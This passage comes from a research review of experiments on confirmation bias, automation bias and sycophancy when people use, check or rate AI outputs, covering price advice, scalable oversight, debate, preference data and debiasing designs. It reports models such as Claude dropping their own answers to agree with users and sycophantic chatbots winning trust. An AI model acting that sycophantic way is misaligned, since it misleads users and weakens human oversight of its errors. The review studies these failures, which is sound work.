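Both models gave less weight to absurd prices. But when challenged, Claude gave up its own recommendation for almost any plausible price, and it made little difference who suggested it. When the suggested price was $78, Claude adopted it 95 per cent of the time if it came from an intern and almost 100 per cent if it came from McKinsey. After up to four more challenges, it had accepted $160 in 83 per cent of conversations. In one of these, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a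 shirt. When told that an intern preferred $160, it reclassified the shirt as a luxury product and described $48 as a risk to the brand.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models more than the same suggestion made beforehand. The evidence for GPT is mixed because it often settled near a suggestion without matching it. When GPT saw $70 beforehand, it came within $2 of that price 85 per cent of the time. The published figures suggest that it did so only about 69 per cent of the time after up to five challenges. The two conditions also differed in more than timing, because only the later message expressed doubt about the model's answer.

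Sycophancy or anchoring describes the models' behavior better than confirmation bias, the term Cohen and Hage-Youssef use. A model with confirmation bias would stick to the price it had already recommended, but Claude did the opposite.

An AI's agreement is almost worthless as evidence if it would have agreed with whatever answer the user favoured. Suppose a manager who favours $78 challenges Claude's first answer, and Claude switches to $78 and gives new reasons. Claude would have switched just as readily to $52 for a colleague who favoured that. If the manager becomes more confident, an experimenter might record confirmation bias. But her mistake is to treat her own number as a second opinion, and she could do that without preferring advice that agrees with her.

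### When the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots can now draw on earlier conversations, so users' views may affect the answers they get even if they don't state those views in the current conversation. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, registered a trial at University College London to test whether this memory makes AI predictions lean towards users' views, and whether users take this into account.

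The researchers plan to recruit 1,000 participants. Each will first talk to an AI interviewer for five minutes about President Trump's policies on trade and the economy, including where they think public approval is heading. Participants will then estimate the probability that his approval rating on each issue will rise over the next month, with a bonus for accuracy. About 200 will do this without an AI assistant. Most of the others will be randomly assigned in equal numbers to an assistant that can read their interview or one that can't.

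For every prediction an assistant gives, the researchers will generate another from the same request with the opposite memory setting. Keeping the request the same isolates the model's contribution. They expect memory to widen the gap between the predictions the AI gives to people who think approval will rise and those it gives to people who think it will fall. They also expect it to widen the gap between the two groups' own final predictions.

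Suppose a participant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that approval will rise, and an assistant without memory would say 50 per cent because it has no useful evidence. With memory, the assistant moves halfway towards her estimate in log-odds and answers 60 per cent. If she treats this answer as independent evidence, she will raise her own estimate to 78 per cent. She should stay at 70 per cent, because only her own opinion moved the assistant's answer.

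In an exploratory analysis, Thaler and Wang plan to use a log-odds model to look for this mistake. They will use the answers of people without AI to estimate what each participant would have predicted alone, rather than asking participants for a probability before they see the AI's prediction. This avoids committing participants to a first answer but makes their starting points less precise. If participants give the AI less weight when it has memory, they may be correcting for the influence of their own views, or they may distrust a chatbot that remembers them.

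## Checking and rating AI answers

So far, participants have mostly used AI outputs to help with some other decision. Some people have the job of judging the outputs themselves, by checking whether an answer is right or choosing the better of two. AI developers rely on these judgments to train and test models.

In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict people's choices, then train the AI system to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people choose answers because they agree with them, the system may learn sycophancy. As models improve, their answers also increasingly go beyond what the people testing them know, and a tester who expects an answer to be right may miss its mistakes. Researchers call supervising models in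 this situation scalable oversight.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments on this task in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four hard two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in their own words and then answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually right. It had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

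Questioning the model raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by copying its original answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5 per cent) answered it correctly. When the model had been right, participants were correct about 82 per cent of the time.

People caught mistakes less often than the 37.5 per cent figure suggests. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer this time. In another 12, participants had learned nothing useful, clicked the wrong option by accident or got the answer some other way. In the remaining 40, they had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. So participants exposed the model's mistake by questioning it in only about a fifth of the cases where it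 had made one.

Before questioning the model, half the participants also read arguments it had written for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did clearly better than the others when the model's original answer was wrong.

This could mean that the arguments reduced confirmation bias, but they may just have made participants trust the model less. Someone who trusts a model less will miss fewer of its mistakes, even if they are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who read the arguments moved 1.07 log-odds towards the model's answer, compared with 1.60 for the others, and Recchia and colleagues found no clear sign that the reduction was larger when the model was wrong. Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall,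 probably because the model was right on most questions and they were less sure of its answers.

The main analyses don't separate participants whose first guess matched the model's answer from those whose guess didn't. Study 1 therefore measures how much people defer to a model, but not whether they defer more readily when it agrees with them.

An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues (2026), in a shorter version of their paper, reanalysed its transcripts. On factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. The researchers suggest that people did well partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, which will help less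 as models come to know nearly everything their checkers know. The number of messages is weak evidence for this, though, because people probably ask more about harder questions.

### Twenty minutes of online research

Participants in Study 2 had more time and more reason to make an effort. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, for at least $840, to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects as before. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer with reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

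Half the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. These didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent in the group that received them and 74 per cent in the control group. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

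More importantly, researching GPT-4's answers made participants surer of them even when they were wrong. The table shows the approximate effect on someone in the control group who started undecided. The figures are calculated here from the published averages, assuming that people trusted right and wrong answers equally before researching them.

| | GPT-4 was right | GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
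| Before seeing its answer | 50% | 50% |
| After reading its answer | 69% | 69% |
| After research | 88% | 78% |

Research helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong. But Recchia and colleagues conclude that seeing its answer first induced confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became surer whenever they found support for any of its claims, even if the support did not bear on its conclusion. Some participants later received a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, and they too became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers.

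Under this report's definitions, this would be an unusual form of confirmation bias, because participants would first have adopted the view from GPT-4, perhaps through automation bias, and then interpreted the evidence in its favour.

### Would a fair-minded person have done the same?

Deference to GPT-4 is enough to explain the rise from 50 to 69 per cent. The model was right 75 per cent of the time, so participants with no view of their own could reasonably have trusted it slightly more than they did.

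Becoming more confident in an answer after finding nothing wrong with it can also be reasonable. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it was correct. Suppose a person is 75 per cent sure that GPT-4's answer is right. If her research would expose 30 per cent of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one, finding no problem should raise her confidence to 81 per cent.

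But if she researches many of GPT-4's wrong answers, she will discover that some are wrong, and her confidence in those will fall to zero. Her average confidence in its wrong answers will drop from 75 per cent to about 57. If she found fewer mistakes, the drop would be smaller, but someone who judged the evidence correctly would not become surer of wrong answers on average. The participants did become surer, which deference alone doesn't explain, and this is the best evidence for the researchers' interpretation.

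Participants may have kept their second probability low because they knew they were about to do research, which could explain part of the rise that followed. But it would explain a rise only from 69 to 75 per cent, and a fair-minded person would still have ended below 75 per cent on the wrong answers.

A more serious possibility is that the evidence was misleading. GPT-4 learned from text much like the pages that participants were reading, so if those pages suggest the wrong answer to a question about hearsay, they may have led both GPT-4 and the participant to it. A participant who treats the pages as independent support for GPT-4's answer will become too confident, as the radiologists did when they ignored the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. She can make this mistake without favouring GPT-4's answer.

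To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to see the AI's answer either before or after doing their own research. By the end, both groups would have had the same opportunity to find evidence and would know the AI's answer, so by Bayes' theorem the order shouldn't matter. If people who saw the answer first ended up more confident in the AI's wrong answers, seeing it must have affected what they looked for or how they interpreted it. If the web itself was misleading, people who researched first would lean towards the same mistakes before seeing the AI's answer.

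The researchers also had ten people answer the questions using web searches alone. They were 73 per cent accurate on average, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answers. This doesn't show that GPT-4's answers were useless, because with only ten people the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 82 per cent, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to this group at random. To tell whether the web was misleading, the researchers would need the group's accuracy on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, not just its overall accuracy.

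Of the ten people who didn't see GPT-4's answers, two scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than any of the 106 who did, and two others scored 50 and 58 per cent, lower than nearly all of the 106. Most people who saw its answers scored close to its own 75 per cent, as they would if they usually followed it. Seeing the answers may have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the strongest.

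In the 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias may be weaker when the checkers are experts or have better tools.

### Two AI debaters or one adviser

One proposed tool is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each system is meant to point out mistakes in the other's argument that the person would miss. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 34 people who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, selected for their views from 650 candidates.

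These judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave an initial answer, went through three rounds of discussion and answered again. In some sessions, two copies of the model GPT-4o debated the claim. In the others, a single copy argued for a side the researchers had assigned, which was correct about half the time.

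| Accuracy before and after | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64% → 71% | 62% → 69% |
| Single adviser | 63% → 56% | 59% → 64% |

Overall, judges were 70 per cent accurate after a debate and 60 per cent accurate after hearing a single adviser. Debate's advantage was 15 percentage points among mainstream judges and five among sceptics, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

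The two groups were also about equally accurate at the start, so their general beliefs seem to have made little difference to how well they judged these specific claims. Someone who doubts the official account of the pandemic may have no opinion about which mask blocks more germs. A better test of confirmation bias is to compare cases where the adviser agreed with a judge's first answer to a claim with cases where it disagreed. Rahman and colleagues also report results split this way, and the switching rates below are calculated from their figures.

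| Single adviser | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Right | 135 | 10% |
| Agreed | Wrong | 90 | 19% |
| Contradicted | Right | 140 | 51% |
| Contradicted | Wrong | 83 | 75% |

Judges switched answers in about 60 per cent of the sessions in which the adviser contradicted them. This seems at odds with the researchers' statement that disagreement with judges' initial beliefs "frequently triggers resistance". Judges became less accurate in these sessions because they gave in too often, abandoning 71 right answers and only 62 wrong ones. Mainstream judges abandoned right answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for sceptics.

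In the 90 sessions where judge and adviser were both wrong, judges kept the wrong answer 81 per cent of the time. This looks more like confirmation bias, but the judges had just heard three rounds of argument for that answer and none against it, so an unbiased judge might have kept it too.

Debate may therefore have helped mainly by protecting people from a persuasive adviser. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. The comparison also favours debate, because the single adviser had to defend the wrong side half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare debate with a model giving its normal answer, which is harder to beat. At the time of writing, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with a method like debate than with a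 leading model's own answers.

### Attitudes to AI and missed errors

People who check AI outputs also have opinions about AI in general. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and deliberately included errors in some. They had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI and automation at least a week earlier, so the task could not have influenced those answers.

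People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics rejected more suggestions of every kind, including correct ones.

Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics make better checkers, but the design gave sceptics an advantage. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and the AI's suggestions were wrong for four of them. Rejecting every suggestion would therefore have been right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for accepting them all. If the AI had been right in 95 per cent of cases, the sceptics might well have been the less accurate group, because they tended to reject correct suggestions.

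The result also fits automation bias better than confirmation bias. A person who likes AI and accepts its figures is deferring to the machine, and has no prior estimate for those figures to confirm. It would be confirmation bias if people who liked AI discounted evidence that this AI was unreliable. The experiment partly tests this, because the first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no clear difference to how people treated the later suggestions, but the emissions checkers received no feedback, so many may not have noticed when the first three were wrong. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment with cooking videos, by contrast, the order in which students saw a system's strengths and weaknesses did affect how many errors they made.

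Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. They caught 82 per cent of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

### Do raters reward agreement?

When people compare two answers, they may choose the one that matches their own view. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same.

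Whether an answer matched the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. But the effect was modest, as no feature changed the chance that people would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

In a separate test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd-workers chose between an answer that persuasively agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This is weak evidence of confirmation bias, because the workers were judging a mistake in someone else's message. Those who chose the agreeing answer may have shared the misconception, or the answer may have persuaded them. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude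 2 had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time.

An answer can also agree with a user because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. In tests, the grader's labels matched human judgments about 92 per cent of the time. The researchers applied the grader to Anthropic's data and two other collections: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, where people in five countries compare four answers at a time.

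The table shows how often people preferred the more supportive answer, minus how often they preferred the less supportive one, in percentage points. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
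| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't generally prefer flattery. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and in Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less supportive answer to invalid moral claims.

Chatbot Arena is the exception, since the preference for support was strongest there when the claim was invalid. Its voters usually compare answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's workers judged answers as if they had written the requests. So the strongest preference for unwarranted agreement came from people who probably held the views in question, as confirmation bias would predict. But unlike the 2023 analysis, these figures don't control for other features of the answers. The supportive answers may also have been kinder or better written, which could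 matter a lot when someone asks about a quarrel with their sister.

### How users rate agreeable assistants

In an experiment, researchers can control how much an answer agrees with the user, which they can't do with preference data. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

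Participants trusted the sycophantic AI more, were more willing to use it again and rated its replies as better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint that covers two of the experiments, found that quality ratings were about 9 per cent higher in both. People who had used the sycophantic chatbot to discuss a conflict of their own also rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends.

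The researchers tested replies in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral one, and told some participants that a person had written the reply. Neither the style nor the stated source significantly affected how much participants thought they were in the right, so friendly wording alone is less likely to explain the result.

People don't always give an AI better ratings when it agrees with them more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers told one version to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They measured accuracy separately, by having a simulated user repeatedly push a wrong answer.

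| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the version with no special instructions 4.41 and 4.26. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern for advice about conflicts at home and at work. Its participants could tell supportive replies from excessively flattering ones, and they did not consistently rate the most flattering replies as better. Developers who train on ratings may therefore have a reason to make a blunt model more agreeable, but little reason to make an agreeable one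 more flattering.

The low ratings for the accuracy-first version may have little to do with confirmation bias. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its tendency to disagree, and participants marked it down most heavily for respect. A fairer comparison would be between people in the accuracy-first group whose opinion the model supported and those whose opinion it challenged. If those it supported rated it much higher, tone would be a less likely explanation.

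Participants may also have liked approval more than agreement. The two usually go together, but Cheng and colleagues describe an exception in which a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the AI replies that the user did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's stated belief but flatters them. Someone with a confirmation bias should rate it lower than a reply agreeing that they did wrong, while someone who wants approval should rate it higher. Researchers could test this by asking people before the conversation how much they blame themselves.

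## Experiments that try to reduce the bias

An experiment that tries to reduce a bias also tests an explanation of it. If people follow wrong AI advice because checking it takes effort, giving them more time should help. If they follow it because they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, asking for their answer first should help. Most of the experiments below try to reduce automation bias or anchoring, and few record what participants thought before they saw any AI output, so the results are only indirect evidence about confirmation bias.

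A remedy for bias has to help people tell good advice from bad, but it can seem to work just because it makes them trust the AI less. Suppose an AI contradicts a user on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 60 of them. If she accepts 80 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong, she follows 32 wrong answers and gets 56 questions right. If a warning cuts her acceptance of both right and wrong answers to 60 per cent, she follows 24 wrong answers but gets only 52 questions right.

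### Answering before seeing the AI

Some designers try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. People relied less on wrong recommendations with these designs than when they were simply shown a recommendation and an explanation. But they also trusted and liked these designs less, and Kornowicz (2024) notes in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that people did not make better decisions overall.

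The remedy helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition"). This supports the idea that people over-rely on AI partly to save effort. It is weaker evidence about commitment to a first answer, because someone who only has to wait for the AI's advice doesn't have to commit to an answer beforehand.

The study of veterinary radiologists described earlier tests whether answering first helps experts, because only the two-step group answered before seeing the AI's findings. Fogliato and colleagues compared the groups on findings that radiologists seldom dispute, where the right answer is most reliable. When the AI was right, the one-step group was right 96 per cent of the time and the two-step group 94 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the one-step group was right 62 per cent of the time and the two-step group 66 per cent. Answering first therefore seems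 to have made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Across all findings, the one-step group was 91 per cent accurate, the two-step group 90 per cent, and the AI alone 94 per cent.

The display also allowed a closer look at anchoring, because a red flag appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60 per cent. The one-step group reported 48 per cent of the findings just above this threshold and 20 per cent of those just below it, a gap of 28 percentage points. In the two-step group, the gap was 15 points. But that group had first judged the findings without seeing any flags and then changed its judgements very little, so much of its gap probably came from differences between the findings themselves. The effect of seeing the flags early is therefore closer to 13 points, the difference between the two gaps, than to 28.

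Seeing the AI first mattered mainly for findings that were not medically urgent. When the AI flagged one of these, the one-step group reported it 76 per cent of the time and the two-step group 65 per cent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Perhaps the radiologists relied less on the flags and looked harder when a mistake would do more harm. But Fogliato and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, and it involves just 19 people.

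### How one bias can hide another

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's output may reduce automation bias by making them attached to that answer, which is a form of confirmation bias. In the model by Rastogi and colleagues, people agree less often with an AI that contradicts them if they give its output less weight or their own prior belief more weight.

The woman who was 70 per cent sure that an email was a scam, and whose AI was right 80 per cent of the time, might give the AI one and a half times the weight she should. Writing down her answer first would not change that weight, but it would make her count her own view twice.

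| | Correct confidence that it is a scam | Too much weight on the AI | Too much weight on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels it a scam | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| AI labels it genuine | 37% | 23% | 40% |

The two errors nearly cancel out when the AI contradicts the person evaluating it, so she ends up close to the right answer, but they add up when the AI agrees with her. An experimenter who looked only at contradicting advice would report that the remedy had worked, even though the remedy had made false confirmations more convincing.

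To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to measure people's confidence after they receive advice that agrees with their first view, both when they have committed to an answer beforehand and when they haven't. Researchers would also need to infer the first view of anyone who didn't write it down. Buçinca and colleagues reported a drop in reliance on wrong advice, but that result can't answer this question.

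### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Rastogi and colleagues tried giving people more time with the AI's prediction. Their 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After practising on 15 students, they judged 36 more with the AI's prediction shown from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early.

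For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants had learned enough to catch many of these errors. They disagreed with 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. More time did not make them more likely to disagree in general, since they disagreed with the AI on the other 28 students only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. If nothing else changed, the extra time would have raised their accuracy over all 36 students by about four percentage points.

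This result supports the theory that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it until they run out of time or patience. It also fits the pathologists' heavier reliance on AI during a countdown. But the evidence is not strong, because the estimated gain per extra second was about one percentage point, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 1.8.

A second experiment, with 479 people, had less encouraging results. The researchers gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence in its prediction was low and 10 seconds when it was high. They also told one group of these participants whether the confidence was low or high.

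| Help and time per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference here. On the students in the last column, people with 25 seconds were only about one point more accurate than people with 18. Based on the first experiment, we would expect a gap of seven or eight points, although its reversed predictions may have been unusually easy to catch. The combination of extra time and a warning that the AI was unsure did help, but no group received the warning without the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether the time contributed anything.

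Even with both, participants did far worse on these students than people who had never seen the AI's prediction, and they were no more accurate overall.

The schedule may also have lowered trust in the AI. Participants who got more time on uncertain cases, without knowing why, agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent among those who always had about 18 seconds per case. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending longer on the AI's weaker predictions made it seem worse than it was.

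Time helps only if people use it to look for reasons the AI might be wrong. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers had about 20 minutes for each question, but on average they became more confident that its wrong answers were right.

### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

A more radical remedy is to stop giving people an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses a possible answer to examine and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely answers or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask for the evidence against it, then do the same for heart failure.

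An AI that presents evidence without recommending an answer should reduce automation bias, because users have no answer to defer to. Its effect on confirmation bias is harder to predict. Users see evidence against their own view, but they also choose which possibilities to explore, and they could stop once they find support for the one they already favored.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind and tested it in two experiments. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price from six features, such as its age and location. For each possible price, the system showed how strongly each feature counted for or against it:

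weight of evidence = log (chance of the feature at this price / chance of the feature at the other prices)

Suppose 40 per cent of high-priced houses are new, but only 10 per cent of other houses are. Being new then has a weight of log 4, or 1.39, in favour of a high price, the same weight as the AI's label in the email example. A negative weight counts against a high price. The system treated the features as independent, so it could add up their weights.

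One group saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. Another saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it, and a third saw only that evidence. Participants divided 100 points among the prices to show how likely they thought each was. The group that saw evidence for every price made the most accurate judgments. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong than the group given recommendations did, but they also missed slightly more of its correct answers. This is better than a general loss of trust, which would not have improved accuracy because the AI was usually worth following.

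Participants could still have worked out the AI's recommendation by comparing the total weights for each price. The researchers had trained the AI on equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses, so it would have recommended the price with the highest total. In their written reasons, people in this group relied more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge. One would expect the opposite if the design had encouraged them to defend their first impressions. But the researchers did not record those impressions, so the gain in accuracy could have come entirely from less deference to the AI.

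### A test that found no improvement

Kornowicz ran a similar test in October 2024 and found no gain. His 375 participants, all in Germany, each saw 20 facts about four people, such as their age, education and health, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus, up to £6.

He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Giving a claim 80 per cent scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178.

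| Help | Average Brier score | Average seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group, which used the system closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst score. Kornowicz found no significant difference among the five groups, and the scores are noisy because each participant judged only four people. Still, the gap between the last group and the group with only a recommendation is about three times its standard error. That ratio exaggerates the evidence because this gap is the largest of the ten between pairs of groups, but the result gives no reason to think that the system helped.

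The results may conflict less with those of Le and colleagues than they seem to. Le and colleagues showed people some of the evidence from the start. The closest equivalent in the later experiment is the group that saw all the evidence without having to ask for it. On average, this group also did better than people who saw both the evidence and a recommendation, but the difference is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. People may also find it harder to use 20 facts to judge income than six to judge a house.

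The group with evidence on request provides a small test of selective exposure, because separate buttons opened the evidence in favour and the evidence against, and participants could have opened only the side they agreed with. Most (63 per cent) opened both sides for all four people, usually within seconds of each other. One-sided searching was therefore not the main problem, although participants may still have read the two sides differently. The slider started at 50 per cent and participants recorded no first estimate, so the clicks can't show which side a participant already favoured.

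A related remedy is to give people arguments for both answers. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, this helped participants catch GPT-3.5's mistakes, but it may have done so by making them trust the model less.

### Lower thresholds for evidence

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, March 2026) argues that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. It suggests that when a system only supplies evidence, people's mistakes mainly reflect their own threshold for how much evidence is enough. A recommendation changes that threshold, so people's mistakes depend partly on the AI's advice, even if their total number stays the same.

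In one experiment, 290 people in the UK looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. Some sets contained misleading words that seemed to fit the theme. One group had no AI. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4, which were right 70 per cent of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendations, another saw them with an explanation, and the third saw them with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

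Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The second quantity is the threshold:

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent themes that they accept. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A threshold of zero means people lean towards neither yes nor no, and a positive threshold means they lean towards no.

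People with no AI had a threshold of 1.16. Recommendations alone lowered it by 0.19, recommendations with an explanation by 0.34, and recommendations with the exploration tool by 0.21. The exploration tool without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. The groups were about equally accurate, but people who used the exploration tool without a recommendation took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who saw only a recommendation.

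People with no AI leaned heavily towards answering no. Recommendations moved their thresholds closer to zero, which is neutral, though Benk and Miller call the lower thresholds a hidden bias. If people's ability to tell real themes from false ones was moderate, at 1 on the theory's scale, a threshold of 1.16 would mean accepting 25 per cent of real themes and 5 per cent of false ones. Lowering it to 0.82, as recommendations with explanations did, would raise these figures to 37 and 9 per cent. That would be better if half the themes were real and both kinds of mistake were equally serious. It might not be an improvement in a criminal investigation, where a false match could ruin an innocent person's life.

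A lower threshold also doesn't show that people had relaxed their standards. If GPT-4's recommendations were yes more often than people's own answers would have been, following some of them would be enough to make people answer yes more often. The evidence-only group did not differ significantly from people without AI, but it may not have differed from people with a plain recommendation either. The effects for the two AI groups differ by only 0.10, with a standard error of roughly 0.06 if the groups were similar in size.

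The paper also reports that experts are as susceptible as novices, based on the finding that people who knew more about the task had about the same thresholds as others. Supporting that claim would require evidence that recommendations lowered both groups' thresholds by the same amount, since experts and novices could have equal thresholds on average and still respond quite differently to advice.

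This work shows why accuracy alone is an incomplete test of a remedy. Two systems can produce the same number of mistakes but different kinds, and only one kind may matter much to the people affected. The work does not measure whether people favour advice that fits their own view, because participants did not answer before seeing the AI output.

### Written explanations and advance information

Ha and Kim (2024), in *Improving Trust in AI with Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, tested four strategies for reducing confirmation bias. They randomly assigned each participant to one strategy and one of three types of explanation, giving twelve combinations. They showed participants an AI's outputs with explanatory information, then studied trust and confirmation bias through participants' behaviour and stated attitudes. They also examined whether the effects depended on how long participants watched.

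Written explanations produced more trust than visual ones, and they were especially useful to people who decided quickly. Giving users information in advance reduced bias.

That second result would fit the idea that people rely on their own view when they know too little to judge the AI's. Advance information could help them interpret an unfamiliar output, or it could make them more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends, including its mistakes. Kovach and colleagues found that telling people how accurate an AI was hardly changed how they revised their beliefs, so advance information doesn't always help.

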